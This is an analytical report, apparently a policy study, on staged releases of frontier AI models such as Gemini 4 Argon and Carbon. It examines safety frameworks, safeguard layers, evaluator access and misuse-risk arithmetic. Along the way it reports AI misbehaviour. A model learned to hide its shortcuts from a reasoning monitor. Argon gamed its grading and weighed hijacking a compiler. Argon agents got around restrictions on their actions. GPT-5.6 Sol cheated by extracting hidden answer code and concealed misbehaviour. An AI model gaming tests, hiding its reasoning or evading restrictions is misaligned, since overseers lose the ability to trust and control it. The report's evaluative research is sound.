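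Google seems to have opened Argon more widely than it first planned. At the preview, it intended to release the model first to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). On 13 October, Google announced that the model was "now available for everyone". It is unclear whether "everyone" included people without a subscription, or whether Ultra subscribers got it first. By the end of the month, Argon was available in the Gemini app and AI Mode, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

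Google limited Carbon to a narrower group and left it out of the free version of the API. The News International reported that Google labelled Carbon for the "most complex work" and Argon for "code & analysis" in the Gemini app.

The News International put the price of Ultra at $100 a month, while Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* put it at $200. Google may sell two versions of the plan in the United States, as it does in India, where Hindustan Times listed prices of ₹6,500 and ₹19,500.

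### Who belongs to Fairwind

Google started the Fairwind Program on 2 September, four weeks before it announced Argon. The programme originally combined a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, a tool that finds, verifies and repairs software flaws (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google Cloud customers outside the programme could also use CodeMender, but only with publicly available models.

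A partner may give access only to employees in its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Google's ban on sharing access therefore applies within the partner organisation as well as outside it. A bank's software developers can't use the restricted models just because its security team can.

Google already had more than 650 partners when the programme started, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Snowflake. It gave each model to only some of these partners at first, so far fewer organisations may have tried Argon or Carbon early.

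Another partner, the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, used Argon to find a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use. Earlier frontier models had missed the flaw, which exposed sensitive personal information. Google did not name the software or say whether its developer had fixed it, according to Help Net Security. The discovery is a good example of what early access is for, but Wiz is not an independent customer.

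### What the first users could report

The Indian Express reported that Google asked early testers for feedback to help adjust its guardrails, but described the request only in general terms. Flynn lists security conditions but no duty to report jailbreaks, accidents or requests the model wrongly refused.

The partners' feedback may have had limited use for this purpose, because Google planned to give them a different version from the one it would sell. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails".

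A team using this version can tell Google what the model can do, for instance that Argon turned a minor flaw into a full break-in. It can also describe its normal work, so that Google knows which requests a filter should let through. But if its version has no filter, the team can't discover that a filter blocks too much or that a clever prompt gets round it. To find those problems, Google needed red teams or customers with the guarded version. Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards before the wider release.

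### Two reasons for a limited release

BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Kavukcuoglu as writing that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach". Before opening access to Argon, Google wanted to strengthen the model's defences against misuse, its resistance to prompt injection, the monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the sandboxes in which it runs.

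Flynn gave a different reason when the programme started, that early access gives defenders a "vital adaptation window" for repairs.

The two reasons require different amounts of time. Google can retrain a filter in days, but a hospital may need months to patch all its machines. Google did not say which reason determined the length of the preview.

### The thresholds that Google could not rule out

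Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report on Argon. Mowshowitz read both and welcomed their length. He quotes Google's main finding, which is that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds. Two are the main thresholds for biological and cyber uplift. Under the current framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The third threshold covers stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to undermine human control.

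The stealth threshold is a "tracked capability level", a category added in version 3.1 of the framework. These levels are lower than the main capability thresholds and cover significant risks that may appear earlier. Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misaligned behaviour, including in its own high-risk internal uses of the model.

Google said only that it couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching these thresholds, not that Argon had reached them. This matters because the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached one of the main thresholds. Still, Argon was a clear step up from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in February had stayed below the alert thresholds for both weapons and evading control.

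Google also added three broader assessments, which covered how far AI had automated AI research inside Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of the company's models, and the models' tendencies. The assessment of tendencies fills a gap in the 2025 tests of Deep Think, which measured whether the model could pursue a devious goal but not whether it would.

Mowshowitz did not think Argon was dangerous enough to raise a major alarm, and he found the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far. But the report frustrated him because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. It also compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures and Gemini 3.8 Flash on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He considered the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, the clearest case.

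He also worried about a wider trend in which developers run many tests and then make an overall judgement. This works if the people judging take safety seriously, but no fixed result would force them to stop if they don't.

### Defences against misuse

Google's defences against misuse start with training. It filters the data, then uses worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model what to refuse. When someone uses Argon, further systems check the exchange:

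- Classifiers, some of them language models with special instructions or training, judge whether a request or answer is harmful.
- Probes look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity.
- Simple pattern-matching rules catch known text, including YARA rules, a format that security analysts use to identify malware.
- Monitors read the model's reasoning.

After launch, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse across an account and can take action against the user. This combination has an advantage over a single filter because the model's answer or reasoning may reveal the purpose of a disguised request. But the layers are not independent, since a request that looks like honest security work could get past all of them for the same reason.

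Google kept many details vague to protect trade secrets, and Mowshowitz would have liked more specifics. According to the model card, the red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without knowing the thresholds, a reader can't tell whether Argon passed easily or barely, and Mowshowitz did not find the phrase reassuring.

### Prompt injection

Mowshowitz called Argon's resistance to prompt injection world class, although Google claimed only that the model resisted the attacks "in most test scenarios". On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, 0.7% of the attacks succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*.

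A 0.7% success rate is low for one attempt but more worrying for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. If each attack had an independent 0.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attackers would also learn from their failures. Google therefore needs to limit what an agent can do after someone has misled it, which is one purpose of a sandbox.

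### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Google uses monitoring as a backup in case training has failed to make the model behave well. Automated monitors check Argon's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. In internal use, they alert a dedicated response team. According to Mowshowitz, Google called monitoring the model's reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

Argon's written reasoning is normally readable, but the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to. Hiding its reasoning makes the model worse at hard tasks, presumably because it can't write down the steps it needs. A monitor is thus more useful against harm that takes complicated planning than against a simple harmful act the model can carry out without much written thought.

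A developer can also damage this safeguard by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, partly because it had learned to leave some of them out. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google therefore avoids using its monitors' output to train its models directly.

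Google also tried to tempt Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring. Argon did not, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

Good behaviour in such tests is hard to interpret because Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to notice that it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, but decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". The decision was right, but it was based on the risk of researchers finding out. A model that reasons this way might decide differently if it believed nobody was watching. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much Argon's awareness of being tested affected the results.

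### When Google considers a release acceptable

Under its framework, Google automatically accepts a model that has reached none of the thresholds. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that its own protection of the weights is good enough. Google considers how effective the safeguards are, including how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks. It also considers the scope of the deployment, what comparable public models already allow, how often people have tried to misuse such models, and how much harm they did.

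Google must also consider how likely someone is to get round the safeguards and how likely the model's capabilities are to improve after the assessment. An internal body must approve the result before external deployment. The framework gives no number for "acceptable", and Google acknowledges in it that the assessments often involve subjective analysis.

Google may have justified the preview by its small scope. A version of Argon without cyber guardrails would score badly on effectiveness, but a few vetted security teams are an accountable audience. When Google opened access more widely, the audience became very large, so the case for release depended much more on the filters and monitors.

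Google can cite a competitor's model as evidence that its own release adds little risk only if that model's safeguards are less effective than its own. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when Google previewed Argon, and the two tied at 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws. But Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for a proof of concept under its standard safeguards, so releasing an equally capable model that was easier to misuse would still have added risk.

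The argument was weaker still for Carbon. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, Carbon scored 54.8% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, according to Hindustan Times. A developer can't point to a rival that already offers the same ability when its own new model is the best available at attacking software.

### The exemption for trusted testers

A footnote to the framework lets Google skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers. Google must still judge the risk as if the model had reached a threshold. For one of the main thresholds, that includes a safety case.

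It is unclear whether Google used this exception for either Gemini 4 model. A few security companies might count as a small number of trusted testers, but 650 organisations with many employees each would be hard to describe that way. If Google did use the exception, it could have begun the preview first and finished the assessment over the following days.

The requirement for misuse safeguards applies only to external deployment, so Google could give its own staff Argon without cyber guardrails under a different standard from the one that applied to Fairwind partners. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insider misuse.

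This is defensible for most employees, since Google knows who they are and can watch what they do. It is less defensible for a stolen account, because a thief signed in as an employee would get a model that refuses very little. The framework is stricter about harm that the model might cause by itself. If a model reaches the stealth threshold, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment as well as an external one.

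### What changed before Argon opened

The public record shows what Google planned to improve during the 13 days, but not how much Google improved it. At the preview, Google said it was strengthening its safeguards and still adjusting the guardrails. It already had red teams, refusals and monitors that could stop a task. At the opening, it described the same kinds of protection in much more detail.

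Outsiders can see the change most clearly in the documentation. Google dates both Argon's model card and its safety post 13 October. If Google followed its plan, the public version also had cyber guardrails that the defenders' version lacked.

A comparison of the rates of successful jailbreaks and wrongly blocked requests on 30 September and 13 October would have been useful. If partners had reported, for example, that they often needed a certain kind of malware analysis, Google could have shown how the filter treated those requests before and after. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether the feedback led to important repairs or whether Google would have released much the same model without it.

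### What Google published about Carbon

In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed no separate card for Carbon. Argon's card is no substitute, because Google last updated it on 13 October, two weeks before Carbon's preview. The best account of Carbon's safety is therefore Google's launch announcement, which Help Net Security summarised.

| What Google measured | Result for Carbon |
|---|---|
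| Attacks that succeeded on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 0%, compared with 0.7% for Argon |
| Successful cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0% |
| Attempted cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.4% |
| Alerts about serious misaligned behaviour during coding with Google's teams | Down almost 80% |
| Actions beyond the scope of a task | Down 26% |
| Doing less than the task required, or "under-service" | Down 29% |
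| Unsupported claims in internal tests | About half as many as Argon |

Carbon overstepped its tasks less and also left less of them undone. This is encouraging because training a model to be cautious could easily reduce overstepping but leave more work undone.

The percentage reductions are hard to interpret without the original rates. A fall of 80% could mean that alerts dropped from 500 to 100, or from five to one. Alerts may also have fallen either because Carbon misbehaved less or because it gave the monitors less to detect, as in the training run that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google's other results make the first explanation more likely, but only an independent check of Carbon's actions could rule out the second.

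Google deliberately tested Carbon's cyber skills without guardrails. Carbon found 88.2% of the vulnerabilities on SEC-bench Pro, which uses real software, and scored 71% on repairing flaws, three points more than Argon. These scores show what a defender with full access could achieve and what an attacker might gain from a successful jailbreak, but not how often the public version would help an attacker.

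The announcement's safety figures do not cover biological uplift, stealth or situational awareness, the areas where Google could not rule out that Argon was close to a threshold. Google may have treated Carbon as a later version of Argon, which would need a full reassessment only if its new abilities could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But Argon left little safety margin, and Google called Carbon a significant leap in cyber defence. Whatever assessment Google did, it had a strong reason to publish the results before paying customers got the model.

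### Whether 13 days is long enough

A preview of this length can reveal common problems. If 100 organisations each gave the model 100 tasks a day, it would complete 130,000 tasks in 13 days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 43,000 tasks at least once. Fairwind's partners could also start quickly, since many had presumably been using Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for weeks.

Google can also act on some of what it learns within days, for example by adding a rule for a new jailbreak or loosening a filter that blocks a routine task. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, tested it with officials and reopened Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

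But the 130,000 tasks would nearly all be security work by professionals with permission to do it. Google would learn little from them about how the model treats a student's biology questions or how a criminal would try to deceive it. The lack of serious misuse during a preview is similarly weak evidence, because Google had chosen the users for their good intentions. Under Google's framework, past incidents count towards the decision to release, so it matters a great deal whose behaviour they reflect.

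Thirteen days is also too short for most repairs. Flynn wrote that CodeMender and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber could produce a verified repair in minutes instead of weeks, but an organisation must then check that the repair breaks nothing else and install it everywhere. For example, Google's AI agents had rewritten more than 800,000 lines of code for an operating system in a safer programming language, but the new code was still going through audits, tests and review when Google announced Argon.

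Defenders keep part of their advantage when the model opens to the public, though. The approved teams can keep a version without cyber guardrails, while an attacker with a subscription has to get past the filters. The adaptation window stays partly open while the filters hold, which is a good argument for a short preview followed by a well-guarded release and makes the quality of the filters more important than the length of the preview.

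Some faults were found only after Google widened access. In late October, the testing company Trajectory Labs found that agents running on Argon repeatedly got around restrictions on their actions, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. A few more weeks with security teams might not have exposed this, since the testers were looking for it and ordinary users would not have been. Google could have gained more by giving such testers the finished public version during the preview and waiting for their results.

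The second preview had an advantage over the first because Google opened Carbon after four weeks of experience with Argon's wider release, which used the same layers of safeguards. That experience covered far more people and kinds of request than any group of defenders could. But Argon was less capable than Carbon, so the experience could help Google find weak filters but could not show what people would be able to do with Carbon's additional skill.

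## How the seven cases compare: decisions, tests and gates

The day count in the table runs from the first outside access until a wider group could use the model. Where developers did not date that access, the count starts at the announcement. For Mythos Preview, the wider group got Fable 5, a newer model with stricter safeguards.

| Case | Reason for holding back | First outside users | Type of gate | Days until wider access | Tests disclosed | What stayed restricted |
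|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Computing cost, further safety tests | Pro subscribers | Paid | 23 (Plus), 81 (free users) | System card on day 23 | Number of queries |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Further safety tests | Trusted testers | Chosen testers, then paid | More than 60 | Full model card when subscribers got access | The mode itself (AI Ultra only) and the gold-medal version |
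| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | Further safety tests | Safety testers | Chosen testers, then paid | 16 | Two sentences in the Gemini 3 Pro card | The mode itself (AI Ultra only) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at exploiting software flaws | About 50 organisations | Vetted | 63 | System card at the announcement | Exploit development and most biology research |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US government request | About 20 organisations | Chosen partners, reportedly with government approval | 13 | System card on the first day, updated on day 13 | The most sensitive cyber functions |
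| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical rating for cybersecurity | Organisations in Daybreak | Vetted | A few | System card at launch | Advanced cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, autumn 2026 | Work on safeguards, time for defenders to make repairs | Cyber defenders in Fairwind | Vetted, then paid for Carbon | 13 for each | 217-page report on Argon, launch figures for Carbon | Versions without cyber guardrails, and Carbon for people who don't pay |

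The waits have become shorter. Up to April 2026, the wider group waited between 16 days and about two months, but since June it has waited no more than 13 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, with no wait between the public and vetted versions. The lasting restrictions, however, have grown. Free users eventually got deep research with a lower limit, while most users of the 2026 models may never get the functions that help build exploits.

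The count leaves out delays before any outsider gets access. OpenAI had announced its concern about Astra almost four weeks before the release, so Astra's few days make the process look hastier than it was.

### Who decides

Of the three companies, OpenAI describes its decision-making most fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, but that the board can reverse the decision.

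At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously. Stelling and colleagues took these details from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Google's framework does not name a decision-maker. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, according to the article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in frontierrisk, a newsletter by staff at the research organisation GovAI. Google names its Responsibility and Safety Council elsewhere, but the framework doesn't describe the council's role.

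The US government intervened in two of the cases. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither intervention followed from a developer's own framework.

### What a threshold changes

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings require safeguards, and Google's thresholds require a response plan or a safety case. Anthropic's policy set no such requirement for cyber ability, even though cyber ability was the company's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

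Crossing an alert threshold rarely stops a release. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons, and Google released it with filters, monitoring and a safety case. Gemini 3 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and Google offered it to the public the day it announced the model. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching three thresholds, so it added safeguards and opened access to the model after 13 days. OpenAI's Critical rating is a much more serious finding than an alert, but it only delayed Astra by weeks and restricted some of its functions.

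This is partly how the frameworks are meant to work. An alert is a warning of danger, so it isn't meant to stop every release. Reaching a higher threshold also leads to safeguards first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and finds deployment safeguards in all twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine. The halt usually applies if the safeguards are not good enough, and the developer judges whether they are.

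The two firmest refusals to release a model, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, did not result from a capability threshold, which shows how much release decisions depend on the people in charge.

Developers rely on judgement well before the final decision. To set priorities for its weapons-related tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind estimated the harm in different scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' views. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" because there was little historical data. Every developer faces this problem because nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

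Some definitions add avoidable uncertainty. Google's tracked level for weapons differs from the main threshold only in covering "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and frontierrisk found no explanation of how the two differ. Two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about which level a model has reached.

The final step is also a judgement. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" after a broad assessment. Google's report on Argon includes such an assessment of AI research, which found that AI had automated some parts of the work but had not significantly accelerated it overall. A benchmark score can inform that conclusion, but someone has to decide how much acceleration is significant.

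### Ability, safeguards and conduct

Developers run three kinds of safety test. Tests of raw ability measure what a model can do with few or no safeguards. Tests of safeguards measure how much of that ability a user can reach when the safeguards are in place. Tests of conduct check how the model behaves by itself, such as whether it cheats or hides a mistake.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why developers need to test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is weak, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would hold for a stronger successor. If a developer tests only the safeguarded version, it doesn't know how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Astra's results under standard and relaxed safeguards showed that the difference between the two can be large.

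The 2025 cases contain little about conduct, whereas Google's October 2026 report on Argon includes an assessment of cheating and overreach.

Which tests a developer should repeat for a variant depends on what has changed:

- Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Anthropic could use one set of ability results for both, but it had to test Fable's stricter safeguards separately.
- A Pro or Deep Think mode gets more thinking time, so it is the ability results that are most likely to be out of date.
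- Further training can change conduct as well as ability. More thinking time could also matter for conduct, because a model that works for longer has more chances to overstep its instructions.

Developers have followed this logic unevenly. OpenAI repeated its biology tests for GPT-5 Pro but relied on o3's results for o3-pro. Google tested dangerous capabilities in each version of Deep Think, but only version 2.5 has a separate entry in its list of model cards. For Carbon, Google published new results on cyber ability and conduct but none on biology.

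Outside evaluators have mostly tested for ability and misuse. Google's report on Argon has a heading for independent testing under each kind of misuse it covers (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment, and it focused on ability again when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reasoned that models' limited ability still does more than their good conduct to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, though it expects conduct to matter more as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial exception because it tested whether Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks.

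Bad conduct can also ruin a test of ability. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

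| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies more on OpenAI's data than an outside evaluation ideally would.

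### How long outside testers get

Outside evaluators usually get days or a few weeks with a model before its release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published dates with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The table gives examples from the system cards and evaluators' reports quoted there.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time available |
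|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's system card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
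| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's own report confirms the four weeks for GPT-5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These examples may not be typical, because many developers do not disclose how long evaluators had. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also omits this, so it is unclear whether evaluators got more time later in 2026.

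Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Of the examples above, only GPT-5 came close. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the 20 days.

When the testing window is short, evaluators tend to use tests they have already built. Charnock and colleagues write that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. This makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model doesn't have.

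Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo, an independent specialist in testing models for deception. Apollo had received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, but it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop.

Long tasks and studies with human participants are also hard to fit into a short testing period. Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours in total. An evaluator with three days could run several such attempts in parallel, but would have little time to learn from them and try a better set-up. A study of whether a model helps biologists needs participants, working sessions and expert grading, which could easily take longer than a week.

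Longer access requires the developer to assign staff to support the evaluators, and it may delay the release. It also means more people learn confidential details of the model. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and practices from other industries can probably manage these risks. They suggest basic access for a minor update and much deeper access for a model with a large jump in ability.

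More time would not solve every problem, because evaluators also need enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that evaluators rarely, if ever, got a model's written reasoning or detailed documents about its training. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without guardrails, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company.

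METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

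The developer may also control what evaluators publish. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

### How the frameworks scored

None of the twelve developers in a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues had promised in its framework to avoid interfering with outside evaluators' findings. Such a promise was one of the study's 65 weighted criteria, which Stelling and colleagues based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and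 gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

| Framework | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion, combined | 54% |

A developer could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that at least one other company had already made. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to analyze AI risks well.

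All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A developer could state a maximum number of deaths or amount of economic damage, but most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned responses are adequate or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

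The scores rate written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a brief framework. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The study also did not check whether thresholds were set sensibly. It discloses that SaferAI, where its authors work, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

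Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but the company explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues considered better practice than the unexplained changes they found at other companies.

The seven cases support the finding about predictability. An outsider who had read the frameworks could have predicted that Google would respond to Deep Think's weapons alert and that OpenAI would strengthen Astra's safeguards, but not who would get each model first, how long the others would wait, or that Anthropic would keep Mythos Preview from the public.

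### From paid gates to vetted access

The cases differ mainly in the type of gate. In 2025, OpenAI and Google used price to limit access to research modes, which need a lot of computing power for each answer. In all four cases from 2026, the first outside users were organisations the developer had chosen or vetted, and the main concern was the models' cyber ability.

Biological risks were already a concern in 2025, but the companies responded mainly with safeguards that applied to every customer. Such safeguards were harder to use in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same help as attackers. Anthropic later added vetted access for biologists too, after Fable's filters began blocking most of their research. This suggests that developers turn to vetting when safeguards obstruct many honest professionals.

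Developers still use paid gates alongside vetting. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes both in one release. In ChatGPT Work, only Pro and Enterprise customers can use the "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default, while the most sensitive cyber functions require verification through Trusted Access. Google used the two gates one after the other for Carbon. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) also reports a free six-month offer for verified academic researchers who use Antigravity, Google's coding platform.

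## How much a limited release lowers risk and how much it teaches

Paid gates and vetting both shrink the group of people who could misuse a model, but they act on different parts of the risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, take their definition of risk from the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. For misuse, five quantities multiplied together give a rough estimate of the harm a release adds:

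expected extra harm = *N* × *m* × *f* × *u* × *S*

- *N* is the number of people with access.
- *m* is the share of them who intend harm.
- *f* is the chance that such a person gets past the safeguards.
- *u* is the uplift, here the amount by which the model raises an attacker's chance of success compared with the next best tool.
- *S* is the severity, or how much harm one successful attack does.

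### What each gate changes

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three ways of releasing the same model.

| | Open to everyone | Paid gate | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (*N*) | 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with bad intent (*m*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Attackers with access | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 on average |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 80% |
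| Uplift (*u*) | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra successful attacks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The subscription requirement excludes 99% of users but only half of the attackers, because people who expect to profit from an attack treat the fee as a business expense. If the price deterred attackers as much as everyone else, only 10 attackers would remain and the risk would also fall by 99%. How much a price improves safety therefore depends on how willing attackers are to pay, which developers don't seem to have measured.

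Vetting lowers both the number of users and the share with bad intent. The developer then relaxes the safeguards, which offsets part of the reduction in risk by making an attacker 40 times as likely to get past them in this example. The vetted release still has a fiftieth of the risk of the open one.

That comparison assumes that all attacks are equally severe. An intelligence service that steals a partner's password could do far more harm than an average criminal, and if it did 50 times as much, the two releases would be equally risky. The share of users with bad intent also never quite reaches zero, as the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview through a supplier showed.

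Neither limiting access to subscribers nor vetting users makes the model less capable. Uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from the model, falls only when the attacker has a good alternative, so it depends largely on what other developers have released.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some evidence about who gets past a paywall. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which any customer can buy. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation.

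One would expect this if vetting and strict filters work, but it is weak evidence that they do. Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Some attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough.

The report's evidence on price is clearer. In one series of break-ins, criminals stole AI access keys from one of their victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A higher price would not have stopped them, because somebody else was paying for the model.

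### What two quiet weeks prove

A limited release also produces evidence about how often a model fails. Suppose 20 partners each run 1,000 tasks a day for 14 days, and nobody sees a failure in any of the 280,000 tasks. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the partners may have been lucky.

If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 280,000 tasks produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 in 93,000 at 95% confidence.

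At 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under that limit would cause about 1,070 failures daily. The preview rules out a high failure rate, but it can't show whether the model would fail about a thousand times a day at that scale or not at all.

Extending the preview lowers this limit slowly. The 20 partners would need 41 years to complete the 300 million failure-free tasks required to bring it down to one failure a day. Even 650 organisations working at the same pace would need about 15 months. A developer can therefore measure very rare failures only after many people are using the model, when each failure may already affect a customer.

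How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, since a thousand deleted databases a day would do far more harm than a thousand wrongly refused requests.

The calculation is also optimistic. It treats the tasks as independent, but 1,000 scans of similar code reveal less than 1,000 different jobs would. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the partners noticed only one failure in ten, the limit would rise to about 1 in 9,300, or 10,700 failures a day.

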